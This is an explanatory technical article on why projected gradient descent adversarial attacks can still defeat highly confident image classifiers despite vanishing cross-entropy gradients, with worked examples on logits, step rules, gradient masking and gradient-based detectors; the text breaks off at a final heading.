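# Vanishing gradients when projected gradient descent attacks a high-confidence classifier, and why the attack can still succeed

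## How projected gradient descent attacks a classifier

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers mostly run it against their own models to learn how easily someone else could fool them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established it as the usual test, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. PGD uses a gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast some measure of error changes as each part of the input changes. When a classifier is very confident in its answer, that gradient shrinks almost to zero, but the attack often still works.

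### Logits, confidence and loss

A classifier takes an input, for instance an image in the form of a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, written $z$. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probability of the predicted class is the classifier's confidence. The largest logit minus the second largest is the logit gap, Δ.

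Suppose a classifier has three classes (cat, dog and ship) and a photograph of a cat produces the logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The gap between the two largest logits is 2, and the confidence is about 84%.

Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to a stated label. The loss is −ln 0.844, or 0.17, for the label "cat" and 2.17 for the label "dog". An output has one loss for each class, so a loss value is meaningful only when the label is specified. Training lowers the loss for the true label, and an attacker tries to raise it.

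Now multiply all three logits by five. The prediction stays the same, but the classifier is far surer of it:

| Logits (cat, dog, ship) | Gap Δ | Confidence | Loss for "cat" | Loss for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 84.4% | 0.170 | 2.170 |
| 20, 10, 5 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.000046 | 10.000 |

Imagine that an attacker finds a change to the photograph that lowers the cat logit by 0.1. In the first row the loss for "cat" rises by 0.016. In the second it rises by 0.0000048, roughly 3,400 times less, although the attacker has made exactly the same progress on the logits. (The loss for "dog" in the second row still falls by a full 0.1, so the fading belongs to one label's loss and not to the whole classifier.)

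### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input $x'$ that is close to a natural input $x$ but that the classifier gets wrong. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, call the search for such inputs an evasion attack. Testing a classifier against these attacks requires a threat model, which defines "close" and "wrong". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the threat model into assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

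An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong class will do, or targeted, where the attacker picks the wrong class in advance. A successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so it is harder to defend a model against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones.

The capability is usually a limit, ε, on the size of the change. Under the max-norm ($\ell_\infty$), no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$), the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε. The two limits allow different changes. An image from CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values, and a common max-norm limit for it is 8/255, about 0.031. An attacker who changes every value by that much covers a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. But a Euclidean limit of 1.74 would also let the attacker change one value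 from 0 to 1, which the max-norm limit forbids.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm matches human perception especially well. Real attackers also have no reason to respect a norm. Carlini and colleagues argue that the norms are still worth using because a model that fails against these small, well-specified changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, although withstanding them guarantees nothing beyond the limit tested.

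PGD in its basic form assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker has the architecture and all the weights and can therefore compute gradients. Few real attackers have this access. Testers assume it because they want to test the worst case, and because a defence that relies on keeping its workings secret tends not to last.

### The update, part by part

Let $B$ be the set of all inputs within ε of the original $x$, let $y$ be the true label, and let $L$ be a loss, typically cross-entropy for $y$. In the form given by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, PGD picks a random starting point $x_0$ in $B$ and then repeats

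$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\left(x_i + \alpha \cdot g_i\right)$$

where $g_i$ is a direction that the attacker derives from the gradient $\nabla_x L(x_i, y)$, and α is the step size.

**The random start** lets repeated runs of the attack take different paths. Mądry and colleagues trained a robust classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD. The classifier's accuracy was 93.2% when the attack used one random start per image, and 90.4% when it used 20 and kept the best result for each image.

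The attack computes the gradient by backpropagation, as in training, but with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, which stay fixed.

The step moves the input in the direction $g_i$ to increase the loss. The name "descent" is slightly confusing because the attack descends the negative of the loss. In a targeted attack, the sign of the step flips, and the attacker decreases the loss for the target label.

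If a step moves the input outside $B$, the projection moves it back in. Under the max-norm, it clips each pixel value separately. For example, if a pixel value was originally 0.500 and ε is 0.031, the value may range from 0.469 to 0.531. If the random start puts it at 0.520 and each step adds 0.008, it reaches 0.528 and then 0.536, and the projection cuts it back to 0.531. Under the Euclidean norm, the projection scales down the whole change to the input so that its length is ε. Implementations for images also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1.

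The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size ε. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can follow a loss that curves.

The direction $g_i$ is where versions of PGD part ways. Three rules are in use:

- The raw step uses the gradient as it is, $g_i = \nabla_x L$. *AuxBlocks*, a paper on a defence built from auxiliary network blocks, prints PGD this way (*AuxBlocks* (2019) attributes the attack to Mądry's group, but its formula has no sign function).
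- The Euclidean-normalised step divides the gradient by its own length, $g_i = \nabla_x L / \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2$. This is the version in *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019).
- The signed step keeps only the sign of each entry, $g_i = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α. Mądry and colleagues use this one, for the modest reason that it makes the step size simpler to choose.

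Tramèr and colleagues derive the second and third rules by choosing, among all steps of a fixed length, the one that most increases the loss to a first approximation. This gives the normalised step when length is measured by the Euclidean norm, and the signed step when it is measured by the max-norm. The raw step has no fixed length. All three are called PGD, so readers cannot tell from the name which one was used.

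### Robust accuracy and gradient masking

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples and reported 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 56.1% after the single-step attack. Accuracy was 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. All three attacks used a perturbation limit of 8/255.

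The classifier was the same in all of these tests, and only the attacker's effort changed. Any adversarial example PGD finds is real, but PGD may fail to find one that exists, so each figure is an upper bound on the true robustness. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains that an attack shows that a change of a certain size is enough to fool the model, whereas a security guarantee needs a size below which no change is enough.

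How loose the bound is depends on the model. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the bound for theirs was fairly tight. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Later testing of their defence broadly supported the reported figure. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reduced the accuracy to 47% at nearly the same limit and saw no sign that the model's gradients were misleading. The conjecture doesn't apply to every classifier, though.

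Projected gradient descent fails when there is gradient masking, which means that a model's gradients do not help an attacker find adversarial examples that exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) contains an early use of the term, for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Goodfellow reads the term broadly, to cover gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed the wrong way, whether or not the defender intended this.

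Goodfellow gives a simple example of gradient masking, in which a staircase function in front of a network rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. The images look the same as before, and the network classifies them in much the same way. But the staircase is flat except at its edges, so the gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no gradient to follow, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

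An attacker can often get around gradient masking by using a substitute model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* describes training a substitute, attacking it, and then using the resulting inputs against the real target. With one setting of a masking defence, the target misclassified up to 71.25% of these inputs. Masking is also common. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

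### Two different things called a vanishing gradient

"Vanishing gradient" is an old term in deep learning that usually refers to an effect of depth. Backpropagation multiplies together one factor per layer, and if most of the factors shrink the signal, hardly any of it is left after enough layers. Athalye and colleagues use the term in this sense for defences that run a network repeatedly and feed each output back in as the next input, which amounts to one extremely deep network. They avoid the problem by rewriting the computation in other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

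In the cat example, the gradient shrinks at the end of the computation, between the logits and the loss. Once softmax gives the true class a probability of nearly 1, the loss is close to its minimum of zero, and moderate changes to the logits barely affect it. This saturation doesn't depend on depth, so it can occur even in a network with a single layer. The gradients of the logits with respect to the input may still be usable.

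Carlini and Wagner found a severe case in defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. As a side effect, the method increased the average sum of the absolute values of an image's logits from 5.8 in an ordinary network to 482 in a distilled one. This saturated softmax so much that the gradient usually rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the logits instead of the softmax output, they found adversarial examples for every image they tried. The distilled network was about as easy to fool as the ordinary one, and had seemed robust mostly because the earlier attacks had no usable gradient.

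### The puzzle

Saturation can occur without an unusual defence. Tramèr and colleagues came across it while reading the code of a published detector, a defence that rejects inputs it judges to be adversarial. They noted that the length of the cross-entropy gradient is often $10^{-5}$ or lower when a classifier is confident, but can be as large as 1 when the top two classes are almost equally likely.

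Vanishing gradients ought to stop PGD. Suppose the gradient has length $10^{-5}$ and the attacker multiplies it by a step size of 0.008 before adding it to the image. No pixel value can then change by more than 0.00000008 in one step. If the gradient stays that small, a thousand steps change a pixel value by at most 0.00008, when the limit allows 0.031. The attack makes almost no progress, and a tester who looks only at the final accuracy would record the model as robust.

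Yet PGD and its relatives regularly defeat high-confidence classifiers. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier to 99.2% accuracy, and networks that accurate are normally very confident in their answers. One step of the fast gradient sign method, with a generous perturbation limit of 0.3, reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. Tramèr and colleagues began their attack on the detector with 100 steps of signed PGD, and the full attack reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0%. So a tiny gradient alone does not show whether an attack will stall or succeed.

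People who measure robustness need to know what determines whether an attack stalls or succeeds, because a stalled attack produces the same high score as a robust model. This also matters to people who build detectors, since some detectors use gradient size or the number of steps an attack needs as evidence of whether an input is genuine.

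## Working out how small the gradient is

The gradient that PGD follows depends on how strongly the loss responds to the logits and how strongly the logits respond to the pixels. Saturation affects only the loss's response to the logits.

### From the loss to the logits

Putting the softmax formula inside the logarithm gives the cross-entropy loss for a stated label $y$ in terms of the logits:

$$L = -\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

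Suppose one logit, $z_i$, rises slightly. The logarithm of the sum rises at the rate $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just the probability $p_i$. The term $-z_y$ changes only if $i$ is the stated label, and then it contributes −1. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_i - 1 & \text{if } i = y \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The gradient with respect to the logits is the list of probabilities minus the one-hot label, which has 1 in the stated label's place and 0 everywhere else.

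For the cat photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities were 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the derivatives of the loss for "cat" are −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042. Multiplying all three logits by five shrinks these derivatives to −0.0000457, 0.0000454 and 0.0000003. The derivatives of the loss for "dog" start at 0.844, −0.886 and 0.042. After the same multiplication, the first two grow in size, and the three become almost exactly 1, −1 and 0.

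This behaviour is useful in training. A course note from the University of Toronto derives the same factor for the weights of a classifier's last layer, where the derivative is (probability − 1) times the layer's input. The derivative reaches zero when the predicted probability matches the target, so training stops adjusting the weights for examples the classifier already gets right. An attacker who reuses the training loss also gets a gradient near zero on these examples, which are the ones the attack starts from.

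### From the logits to the pixels

The chain rule extends the calculation to the input: multiply each logit's derivative by that logit's own gradient with respect to the pixels, and add up the results. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, write the result as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

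Because the probabilities add up to 1, $1 - p_y$ equals the sum of the other classes' probabilities. Substituting that sum and collecting terms gives a more useful form:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

Each term is a direction in pixel space that raises the score of one wrong class relative to the true class, weighted by the probability the classifier assigns to that wrong class. If the classifier is correct and confident, all these weights are small.

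The weights add up to $1 - p_y$, which we'll call the gradient factor. The gradient can't be longer than this factor times the longest of the logit-difference gradients $\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$.

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_y}$ shows how the factor depends on the logits:

$$1 - p_y = \frac{S}{1 + S}, \qquad S = \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_i)}$$

With two classes, $S$ is $e^{-\Delta}$, and the factor is $1/(1 + e^{\Delta})$. Once the gap is more than a few units, each further 2.3 units make the gradient ten times smaller. For a two-class model that predicts the true label:

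| Gap Δ | Confidence | Loss for the true label | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 0.00672 | 0.00669 |
| 11.5 | 99.999% | 0.0000101 | 0.0000101 |
| 16 | 99.99999% | 0.000000113 | 0.000000113 |

A gap of 11.5 produces the $10^{-5}$ that Tramèr's group reported for confident predictions, assuming the gradient of the logit difference has a length of around 1. The softmax scales the gradient by exactly $1 - e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the loss for the true label. When the loss is small, this factor is nearly equal to $L$, so a tester who has printed the loss already knows how much the softmax has shrunk the gradient.

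With more than two classes, the gap only narrows the factor to a range. If all the wrong classes tied for second place, $S$ would be $e^{-\Delta}$ times the number of wrong classes. In a thousand-class model with a gap of 11.5, the factor would then be 0.01. Real classifiers seem to stay much closer to the two-class figure, as the measurements below show.

### Gaps and gradients in trained classifiers

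Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, measured logit gaps for a different purpose, a defence against people who copy a classifier by querying it. They report three image classifiers:

| Test set | Classes | Gap at 10th percentile | Median gap | Gap at 90th percentile | Median probability left for the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.9 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 0.0000008 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 0.0004 |
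| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 0.006 |

The last column is the gradient factor for a typical image, assuming the classifier labels it correctly. In all three rows, it is about 1.5 times $e^{-\Delta}$ at the median gap. So the runner-up class accounts for most of the remaining probability, and $e^{-\Delta}$ is a decent estimate even with 200 classes.

The median CIFAR-10 image has a factor below one in a million, more than ten times smaller than the $10^{-5}$ in the table for two classes, but the factor varies widely between images. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 images have gaps under 3.9 and factors of about 0.02 or more, while another tenth have gaps above 21 and factors of around a billionth. The same attack on the same model can therefore have a usable gradient on one image and almost no gradient on another.

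Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that confidence depends on the quality of the model, not the number of classes. Their Tiny-ImageNet classifier, which started from a strong pretrained network, is more confident than their CIFAR-100 classifier despite having twice as many classes. Three models with different architectures and training are weak evidence for a general rule, but they do show that a large number of classes doesn't prevent the gradient from vanishing.

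That leaves the logit-difference gradients, which could in principle be any size. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large gap and an arbitrarily small loss at one point while its logits change arbitrarily sharply nearby, so high confidence at an input does not guarantee that the logits are stable around it.

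The proof uses a specially constructed classifier, though, and trained networks seem less extreme. Tramèr and colleagues found that the gradient of the margin loss (the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit) tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten. This gradient is one of the logit-difference gradients in the sum above, usually the one with the largest weight. If it varies tenfold while the cross-entropy gradient varies a hundred-thousandfold, nearly all of the latter's variation comes from the softmax.

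Rescaling the logits changes the two parts in opposite directions. Multiplying the cat classifier's logits by five also multiplies their gradients by five, but the gradient factor falls from 0.156 to 0.0000457, so the product is about 680 times smaller. Croce and Hein point out that such a rescaled classifier makes the same decision as the original on every input. It therefore has the same adversarial examples, even though the gradient an attacker would use to find them is much smaller.

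### Before and after the attack succeeds

So far, the loss has used the true label and the classifier has been right. A targeted attack uses the target label instead, and a successful attack makes the classifier wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which studies how rounding distorts these gradients, distinguishes four phases according to whether the attack is untargeted or targeted and whether it has succeeded. The formula for the gradient covers all four because $y$ can be any label. The gradient factor is always 1 minus the probability of the label in the loss.

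Before an untargeted attack succeeds, the attacker is raising the loss for the true label, which is also the label the classifier predicts. If the classifier is confident, the factor that scales the gradient is tiny, and the attack can stall.

After an untargeted attack succeeds, the loss is still computed for the true label. That label is no longer the most likely class, so its probability is at most 0.5 and the factor is at least 0.5. The factor approaches 1 as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class. The gradient in an untargeted attack is therefore weakest at the start and strongest after the attack has succeeded.

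In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for a chosen class $t$. Until the attack succeeds, the classifier does not predict $t$, so the factor is again at least 0.5. If the classifier is almost certain of some class $r$, the sum reduces to a single term, $\nabla_x (z_r - z_t)$, with a weight close to 1. Stepping against that gradient lowers the logit of $r$ and raises that of $t$. When several classes have substantial probability, the weight is split between different directions, which may partly cancel.

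**Targeted, after success.** The target is now the predicted class, and the factor fades as confidence in it grows.

When the classifier is confident, the gradient is therefore small if the label in the loss is the class the classifier currently predicts, and large if the label is any other class.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the phases with outputs from a ten-class classifier, which can be worked through by hand. Numbering the classes from 0, these are the logits before and after a successful attack towards class 1:

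| Class | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 (target) | −1.3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 (true) | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 6 | −2.1 | −2.5 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 9 | −1.5 | −1.8 |

Before the attack, the logit for class 3 is only 0.2 higher than the logit for class 7. Subtracting the largest logit from all of them and taking exponentials gives 1 for class 3, 0.819 for class 7 and 0.273 for class 0. The other seven classes add 0.228, for a total of 2.320. The probability of class 3 is 1/2.320, or 0.431, and the gradient factor for an untargeted attack is 1 − 0.431 = 0.569. For an attack that targets class 1, whose probability is 0.003, the factor is 1 − 0.003 = 0.997.

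After the attack, class 1 has a probability of 0.750 and class 3 has 0.028. An untargeted attack could also have arrived at this output, so the two outputs between them cover all four phases. The last column below repeats the calculation with every logit multiplied by ten, to imitate a much more confident classifier:

| Phase | Label in the loss | Gradient factor | Factor with logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
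| Untargeted, before success | 3 (true) | 0.569 | 0.119 |
| Untargeted, after success | 3 (true) | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Targeted, before success | 1 (target) | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Targeted, after success | 1 (target) | 0.250 | 0.00000004 |

With the original logits, nothing has vanished in any row. The untargeted attack has a healthy gradient even before success, because the classifier was close to undecided. Confidence is what drives the rows apart. (Multiplying the logits by ten also makes their own gradients ten times larger, which does little to rescue the bottom right figure.)

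Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, tracked targeted attacks through the same change on a standard network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They divide each attack into three regions: at least 90% confidence in some other class, less than 90% confidence in any class, and at least 90% confidence in the target. They prove that the cross-entropy gradient tends to the full logit difference in the first region and to zero in the last. Zero is only the limit, though, and at exactly 90% confidence in the target the gradient factor is still 0.1.

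Their measurements agree with the derivation. The attacks ran for 250 steps on 1,000 images, with the gradient multiplied by a fixed constant. The cross-entropy gradient shrank as the attacks went on, and the target's logit levelled off, whereas attacks that worked directly on the logits could keep raising it.

This late fading is harmless if the aim is to count how many images an attacker can fool, since the classifier is already wrong. It is a problem when an attacker builds an adversarial example on a substitute model to use against another model. The attacker wants the target class to win by a wide margin on the substitute, hoping that some of the margin survives the transfer. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that after several steps the other classes' probabilities are close to zero, and that the margin rises quickly and then saturates. *S4ST* (2024), which studies the same kind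 of attack, derives the fading from the same formula and recommends losses that work on the logits.

### The label available to a detector

Suppose a two-class model confidently calls an adversarial version of the cat photograph a dog, with a gap of 11.5. With the label "dog", the loss and the gradient factor are both 0.00001. With the label "cat", the loss is 11.5 and the gradient factor is 0.99999, although the image, the model and the output are the same. People who say that confident adversarial examples have tiny gradients and people who say that they have large ones may therefore both be right, because they may be using different labels.

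An attacker normally knows the true label and uses it. A detector has only the image and the classifier's output. To compute the loss for "cat", it would need the true label, and with that label it could just check whether the prediction matches. It can compute the loss for the predicted label, but that loss is near zero both for a genuine dog that the classifier recognises confidently and for a cat disguised as a dog.

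*Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) starts from the idea that attacks push images to places where the gradient of the loss is large, which is reasonable when the loss is computed with the true label. That loss is not available when the classifier is in use, so the paper's detector measures the gradient of the model's output instead.

*GraN* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) computes the gradient of the loss for the predicted label with respect to the network's weights, and treats a large gradient as a sign of error. As with gradients with respect to pixels, backpropagation starts from the probabilities minus the one-hot label, so a confident mistake should produce a small gradient and go undetected.

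GraN partly avoids this problem by blurring the image slightly before computing the gradient. It takes the label from the unblurred image and the probabilities from the blurred one. If blurring undoes the attack, the classifier goes back to "cat" while the loss is still computed for "dog", so the gradient factor rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Lust and Condurache found that the blur improved detection but that the method could work without it. Blurring can't help in this way if the attack's change to the image survives it.

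How far an attack goes past the decision boundary should therefore affect what such a detector measures. In *Gradient Similarity*, Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018) ran two versions of an iterative signed attack, one that stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake and one that always used its full number of steps. They compared the size of the weight gradient at each adversarial image with its size at the clean original.

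On a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, 93% of the images from the attack that stopped early had a larger gradient than their originals, compared with only 2% of the images from the full-length attack. Dhaliwal and Shintre explain that stopping early leaves an image near the decision boundary, while continuing pushes it into a region where the classifier is confident. The result is consistent with a loss computed for the predicted label. If the loss had used the true label, the extra steps would have raised both the loss and the gradient factor.

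The effect was weaker on MNIST, where the shares were 98% and 64%. There was no effect on a set of Android apps (44% and 50%), where the attacks flipped yes-or-no features instead of adjusting pixel values. So the arithmetic is not enough to predict how every detector will respond to every attack. But on the small colour images, a few more steps of the same attack changed the gradient from unusually large to unusually small.

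## Choosing how the attack turns a gradient into a step

A tiny gradient stalls PGD when the attack uses raw gradient steps, because their length is proportional to the gradient's magnitude. Signed and normalised steps have a fixed length and use only the gradient's direction. PGD can still succeed with these steps because high confidence makes the gradient smaller without changing its direction.

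### The missing sign

An odd result reported by the developers of the detector under examination led Tramèr and colleagues to the problem. The developers had attacked it using PGD with cross-entropy and with the logit-based margin loss, which usually perform within a few percentage points of each other. But at a perturbation limit of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% with the margin loss.

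Tramèr and colleagues suspected a fault in the attack and read the code. The developers had written their own PGD instead of calling a standard library, and their version neither took the sign of the gradient nor normalised it. In other words, it took raw steps. (The developers later said that they had meant to leave the sign out.)

The choice of step rule matters more for cross-entropy than for the margin loss because the cross-entropy gradient varies far more in length. It ranges from $10^{-5}$ or lower up to 1, so no single step size suits it. The margin loss gradient varies by only about a factor of ten, so a fixed step size can work for most images.

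This explanation is a diagnostic remark within one case study, and it is convincing mainly because the arithmetic supports it. Tramèr and colleagues give no table of gradient lengths, and they don't report rerunning the 8.5% attack with the sign restored.

*Gradient Attacks*, an undated tutorial from AI Village, offers a small independent check. It attacks a CIFAR-10 classifier with single steps and reports gradient lengths from 0.003 down to 0.000002. Using the raw gradient mostly failed, normalising it by dividing by its length worked much better, and taking its sign worked best. However, the tutorial gives no success rates, and its comparison of signed and normalised steps is uneven because, at the same step size, a signed step that changes all 3,072 values is about 55 times longer in Euclidean distance than a normalised one.

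### Confidence shortens the gradient without turning it

The gradient of the loss for the true label $y$ is a sum of logit-difference gradients, each weighted by the probability $p_i$ of a wrong class. Dividing each of these probabilities by their total, $1 - p_y$, separates the length from the direction:

$$\nabla_x L = (1 - p_y) \sum_{i \neq y} q_i \,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y), \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j}}$$

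The shares $q_i$ add up to 1 and do not depend on the true class's logit. For the cat photograph, with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for ship, the dog direction has a share of 73% and the ship direction 27%. Raising the cat logit from 4 to 14 would reduce the gradient factor $1 - p_y$ from 0.156 to 0.0000084 but leave the shares unchanged. The overall gradient would therefore keep the same direction, as long as the logits' own gradients stay the same.

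A signed attack uses only the sign of each gradient component, and a normalised attack divides the gradient by its length. Multiplying the gradient by a positive constant changes neither result, so in exact arithmetic each attack takes the same step whether the gradient factor is 0.156 or 0.0000084.

Scaling up all the logits together does turn the gradient's direction towards the runner-up class. Multiplying the cat classifier's logits by five, for example, increases the dog share from 73% to 99.3%. This is rarely a problem for an untargeted attack, which succeeds as soon as any wrong class overtakes the true one. Yu and colleagues reach a similar view by regrouping the sum by class rank. The difference between the runner-up and the leader gets the full weight $1 - p_y$, and the differences further down the ranking get less.

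### Counting the steps on a linear model

A linear model with two classes shows how much the choice of step matters. Let the gap between the true class's logit and the other class's logit be

$$\Delta = w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ has 3,072 entries, as a CIFAR-10 image does, and every entry of $w$ is either 0.2 or −0.2. The attack succeeds when Δ falls below zero. Let the step size α be 2/255, about 0.0078, and the limit ε be 8/255.

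A signed step moves every entry by α in the direction that lowers the gap. The gap therefore falls by α times the sum of the absolute weights, $\lVert w \rVert_1$, which is 3,072 × 0.2 = 614.4. That is 4.82 per step, however confident the model is, and the number of steps is

$$N_{\text{signed}} = \frac{\Delta}{\alpha \lVert w \rVert_1}$$

rounded up. From a gap of 11.5, the attack needs three steps. It changes each entry by 6/255, which is within the limit.

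A raw step is proportional to the gradient, whose entries are the weights times the gradient factor $1/(1 + e^{\Delta})$. The gap falls by

$$\frac{\alpha \lVert w \rVert_2^2}{1 + e^{\Delta}}$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_2^2$, the sum of the squared weights, is 3,072 × 0.04 = 122.88. The numerator is 0.964. At a gap of 11.5, the denominator is about 98,700, so the first step lowers the gap by just 0.00001. Treating the steps as continuous and integrating down to a gap of zero gives

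$$N_{\text{raw}} \approx \frac{e^{\Delta} + \Delta - 1}{\alpha \lVert w \rVert_2^2}$$

For a gap of 11.5 this is about 102,000 steps. The signed count grows in proportion to the gap, and the raw count grows exponentially:

| Starting gap | Signed steps | Raw steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | about 160 |
| 11.5 | 3 | about 102,000 |
| 16 | 4 | about 9.2 million |

Because all the weights have the same size, both attacks move along the same line. They differ only in speed, so the adversarial example that the signed attack finds in three steps also lies in the raw attack's direction.

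This example may understate how many raw steps an attack needs. The gradient of this model's logit difference has a length of 11, so the loss gradient starts with a length of about 0.0001, ten times the $10^{-5}$ that Tramèr and colleagues mention. The count also assumes exact arithmetic. The first raw step changes each pixel value by 0.000000016, and rounding may erase so small a change.

The label in the loss also matters. Suppose the attacker keeps the raw step but lowers the loss for the other class instead of raising the loss for the true one. The gradient factor then starts at 0.99999, and the attack crosses the boundary in 13 steps.

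### Why the gradient recovers

The gradient does not stay small once the input starts to move. This is what happens during the three signed steps:

| Steps taken | Gap | Gradient factor | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.0013 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −3.0 | 0.95 | 10.5 |

As the gap closes, the wrong class gains probability, which is the factor that scales the gradient. The gradient becomes over a hundred times longer after the first step, and by the third it is nearly 100,000 times longer than at the start. A tester who measures the gradient only on the clean image will therefore see it vanish even when the attack is about to succeed.

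Raw steps benefit from the same recovery, but only after the attack has crossed the flat region. The raw attack spends about half of its 102,000 steps reducing the gap from 11.5 to 10.8, and only ten steps on the last two units.

### Raw steps with a very large step size

One could keep the raw step and make α much larger, but the right value depends on the image. For the CIFAR-10 classifier that Ullah and Khojasteh measured, a step size suited to the least confident tenth of images would be millions of times too small for the most confident tenth.

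Too large a step does less harm under the max-norm because the projection cuts it back. If a pixel's gradient entry times α exceeds 2ε in magnitude, the pixel lands on the edge of its allowed range, on the side given by the entry's sign. With a large enough α, the raw attack therefore becomes a signed attack that moves between corners of the allowed region.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, compared signed and raw steps after tuning the step size for each. They tried sizes between 0.2ε and 2ε for signed steps, and a list from 1 to beyond 30,000 for raw steps because the raw gradients were so small. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with a limit of 8/255, seven signed steps reduced accuracy to 43.19%, and seven raw steps reduced it to 44.54%. The raw attack was ahead for the first three steps.

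The results were also close on most of the other models. Signed steps did better in 15 of 19 comparisons. The largest difference, on a CIFAR-10 model with a limit of 16/255, was 14.19% against 19.11%. So raw steps can work, at least with a carefully tuned step size. However, these models were all trained for robustness, which usually makes a classifier less confident, so this was a fairly easy test for raw steps. An ordinary classifier with a median gap of 14 would probably be a harder test.

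Yang and colleagues attribute part of the remaining difference to the projection. After seven steps, 87% of pixel values were at the edge of their allowed range in the signed attack. In the raw attack, 59% were, and many pixels had hardly moved from their starting values. Clipping after every step also discards information about the size of earlier gradients. Their attack adds up raw steps in a separate, unclipped variable and clips only the copy fed to the classifier. This reduced accuracy to 42.88%, slightly lower than with signed PGD.

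The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that an attack can use either the sign or the magnitude of the gradient, and that the choice makes little difference in high dimensions. That fits the tuned comparison, but it is poor advice for a tester who removes the sign from a working attack and leaves the step size at 2/255.

### What the sign costs

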